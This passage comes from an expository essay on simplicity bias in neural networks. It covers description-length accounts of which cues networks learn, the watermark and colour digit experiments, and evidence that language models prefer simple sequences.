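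P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, ε(K) is the error of the best functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits all the examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples with a probability of about 0.1%. The predictions captured the main trends for both kinds of network across several targets and training-set sizes, which supports the view that the initial bias is responsible. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also worsened generalization, but those networks are too large for the same calculation.

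### Choosing between cues

Real data usually contain several cues that predict the label, and a network's bias then affects which of them it uses. In March 2026, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, described this choice with a two-part code. The total cost of a candidate model p is

L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits for the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label from encoding with p instead of the true probabilities. Alice sends the model only once, but the extra bits add up over every example. A simple, inaccurate model should therefore give the shorter message on small datasets, and a complex, accurate one should on large datasets.

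They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each image could carry three cues:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, apart from any labels that the researchers flipped.
- The digit is red or green. In one group of images green means a low digit, and in the other it means a high one.
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge, shows which group the image belongs to. It says nothing about the label by itself, but watermark and colour together determine it.

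The first experiment had no watermark, and three-quarters of the images came from one group. Colour alone therefore gave the right label 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits per label to encode, while shape determined every label and left none. As a made-up example, suppose the colour model takes 50 bits to describe and the shape model takes 1,000.

| Training examples | Total for colour, bits | Total for shape, bits |
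|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 861 | 1,000 |
| 1,171 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,106 | 1,000 |

The switch comes where the 950 bits saved on the model equal the extra bits for the data, at 950/0.81, or about 1,170 examples. A more accurate shortcut delays the switch. If colour were right 90% of the time, it would leave 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 2,030 examples.

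In the second experiment, shape was the simpler cue. The two groups were the same size, so colour alone was useless, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape alone was right at most 85% of the time. The watermark and colour together determined every label, but the network had to learn 100 patterns to use them. As the formula predicts, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones, so more data made them worse at judging images by the digit itself.

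To predict where the switches would occur, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) for each cue by training new networks on data in which only that cue carried information and measuring the prequential regret. They then trained ordinary networks on the full images and shuffled one cue at a time among the test images to see how much accuracy depended on it. Across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

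The networks switched from one kind of cue to the other more gradually than the formula implies, because each candidate model uses a single kind of cue while a real network can rely partly on both. All the networks were small and fully connected, because estimating the regret requires training a new network for each of many dataset sizes.

An older result fits the formula as a special case. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that when a simple cue and complex ones all predict the label perfectly, trained networks use only the simple one. This held even with 249 complex cues and a single simple one, although the networks could learn the complex cues well once the simple one was removed. Here D(p) is zero for every cue, so the model bits alone determine which cue the formula favors at any dataset size.

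Marty and colleagues also suggest that memorization is the rational choice when there are very few examples. That doesn't follow from their formula, because storing labels one by one never takes fewer bits than the uniform code. With so few examples, the shortest description usually has no model.

### The network as its own yardstick

The regret that predicts the switches comes from the same kind of network, trained in the same way, as the networks that make them. Under this code, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples. So the finding is that how fast a network learns each cue separately predicts which cue it will use when they appear together. This could have turned out false, for example if the cues had interfered with one another. But it shows only that networks behave consistently with their own code, and does not measure how far they are from the shortest program.

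Suppose each image also contained 20 binary digits whose parity gave the label. A short program could use this cue, but a network that had as much trouble learning parity as Shaw and colleagues' transformers would learn it extremely slowly or not at all. The cue would then seem either very complex or useless, so the formula would correctly predict that the network ignores it, even though the network had missed a far shorter description than any other available.

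The watermark experiment could have measured such a gap. A plain list of the 100 patterns takes 3,200 bits, and a short program can use the list to look up the group and combine it with the colour. Subtracting the length of this program from the regret for the watermark would give how much longer the network's code is than a known short solution. Marty and colleagues compare the regret only with the networks' behaviour.

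This objection applies less to the experiments with random weights, because Lempel–Ziv complexity is defined independently of neural networks. The argument is circular only if we measure simplicity by −log₂ P(f), the network's own volume code. Under that code, a learner that samples from the posterior necessarily favours short descriptions, since it finds each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to 2^(−codelength). On MNIST it would also come close to the minimum codelength, because specifying one of a few tens of functions takes five or six bits, compared with 100 bits for an arbitrary labelling of the test images.

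The same argument applies to a chaotic network, which also has a volume code but generalizes badly. A preference for functions with short descriptions in the network's own code therefore can't explain generalization by itself. The code must also give short descriptions to the regularities in the data.

Even when simplicity is measured in an independent code, a bias towards it does not guarantee reaching the minimum description length. When the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity, a random network is as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one, and only the training data narrow the choice. In the experiments on seven inputs, 1,000 runs on the same training set ended at many different functions, some simpler than the target and some more complex, whereas an MDL learner would have chosen the shortest description every time.

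The bias may also work against some simple functions. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that random networks tend to compute functions whose output rarely changes when one input changes. Parity has a short program, but its output changes every time one input does, so no function is more sensitive to such changes.

### Languages fixed in advance

The circularity objection seems to require a neutral measure of simplicity, and none exists. Even Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. One can therefore reply that a network's own code is as legitimate as any other, as long as researchers fix it before seeing the data. The stronger reply is to show that networks favour functions that are simple in languages unrelated to them.

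Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested whether language models prefer simple sequences. They generated sequences from arithmetic expressions that use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They listed all the short expressions and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest expression that produces it. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

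GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, which must contain many simple number sequences. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested an untrained model, GPT-2 with random weights. They had it generate ten-symbol sequences of 0s and 1s and defined complexity as the length of the shortest repeating block, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely, and training made the preference stronger. However, this measure of complexity is based only on repetition, so the result covers a much narrower kind of simplicity than the GPT-3 result.

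The third experiment by Goldblum and colleagues is relevant to an objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues, that calling networks simple doesn't explain why their codes suit the data. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and ad clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the features of the architecture that suit photographs didn't help. The networks still had short enough descriptions to guarantee a test error close to the one observed. The regularities that these networks can encode briefly therefore aren't limited to photographs.

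Goldblum and colleagues connect this to the no free lunch theorems, which state that all learners do equally well on average over every possible labelling. Nearly all of those labellings are incompressible, and no learner can predict them. The theorems therefore do not limit a learner that favours simplicity if the labellings people care about are mostly compressible. On ordinary image datasets, the total description was much shorter than the uniform code, even when the researchers included the program that runs the network.

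Wilson also argues that a guarantee based on description length holds for any reference language, or code, fixed in advance, whether or not the network "uses" that code. A badly chosen code weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. Researchers can treat the architecture as given, measure the file size of the trained network, and put that number into the formula for the guarantee. Wilson therefore considers description length the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had found missing.

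The second argument is that, by the invariance theorem, the choice of language changes description lengths by at most the length of a translator between the languages. Wilson estimates this length at a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible for terabytes of data. The argument is convincing for large datasets, but even one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, about nine times the length of the constructed solution for parity.

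The invariance theorem also doesn't apply to a network's own code, whether that code is defined by prequential regret or weight-space volume, because neither is a general-purpose language. Either one can give a function with a short program a very long description, and no translator of fixed length limits the difference. Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that a standard transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it can't run many simple algorithms that would generalize well. They also note that transformers tend to learn shortcuts on recursive problems, and that these shortcuts fail on new cases.
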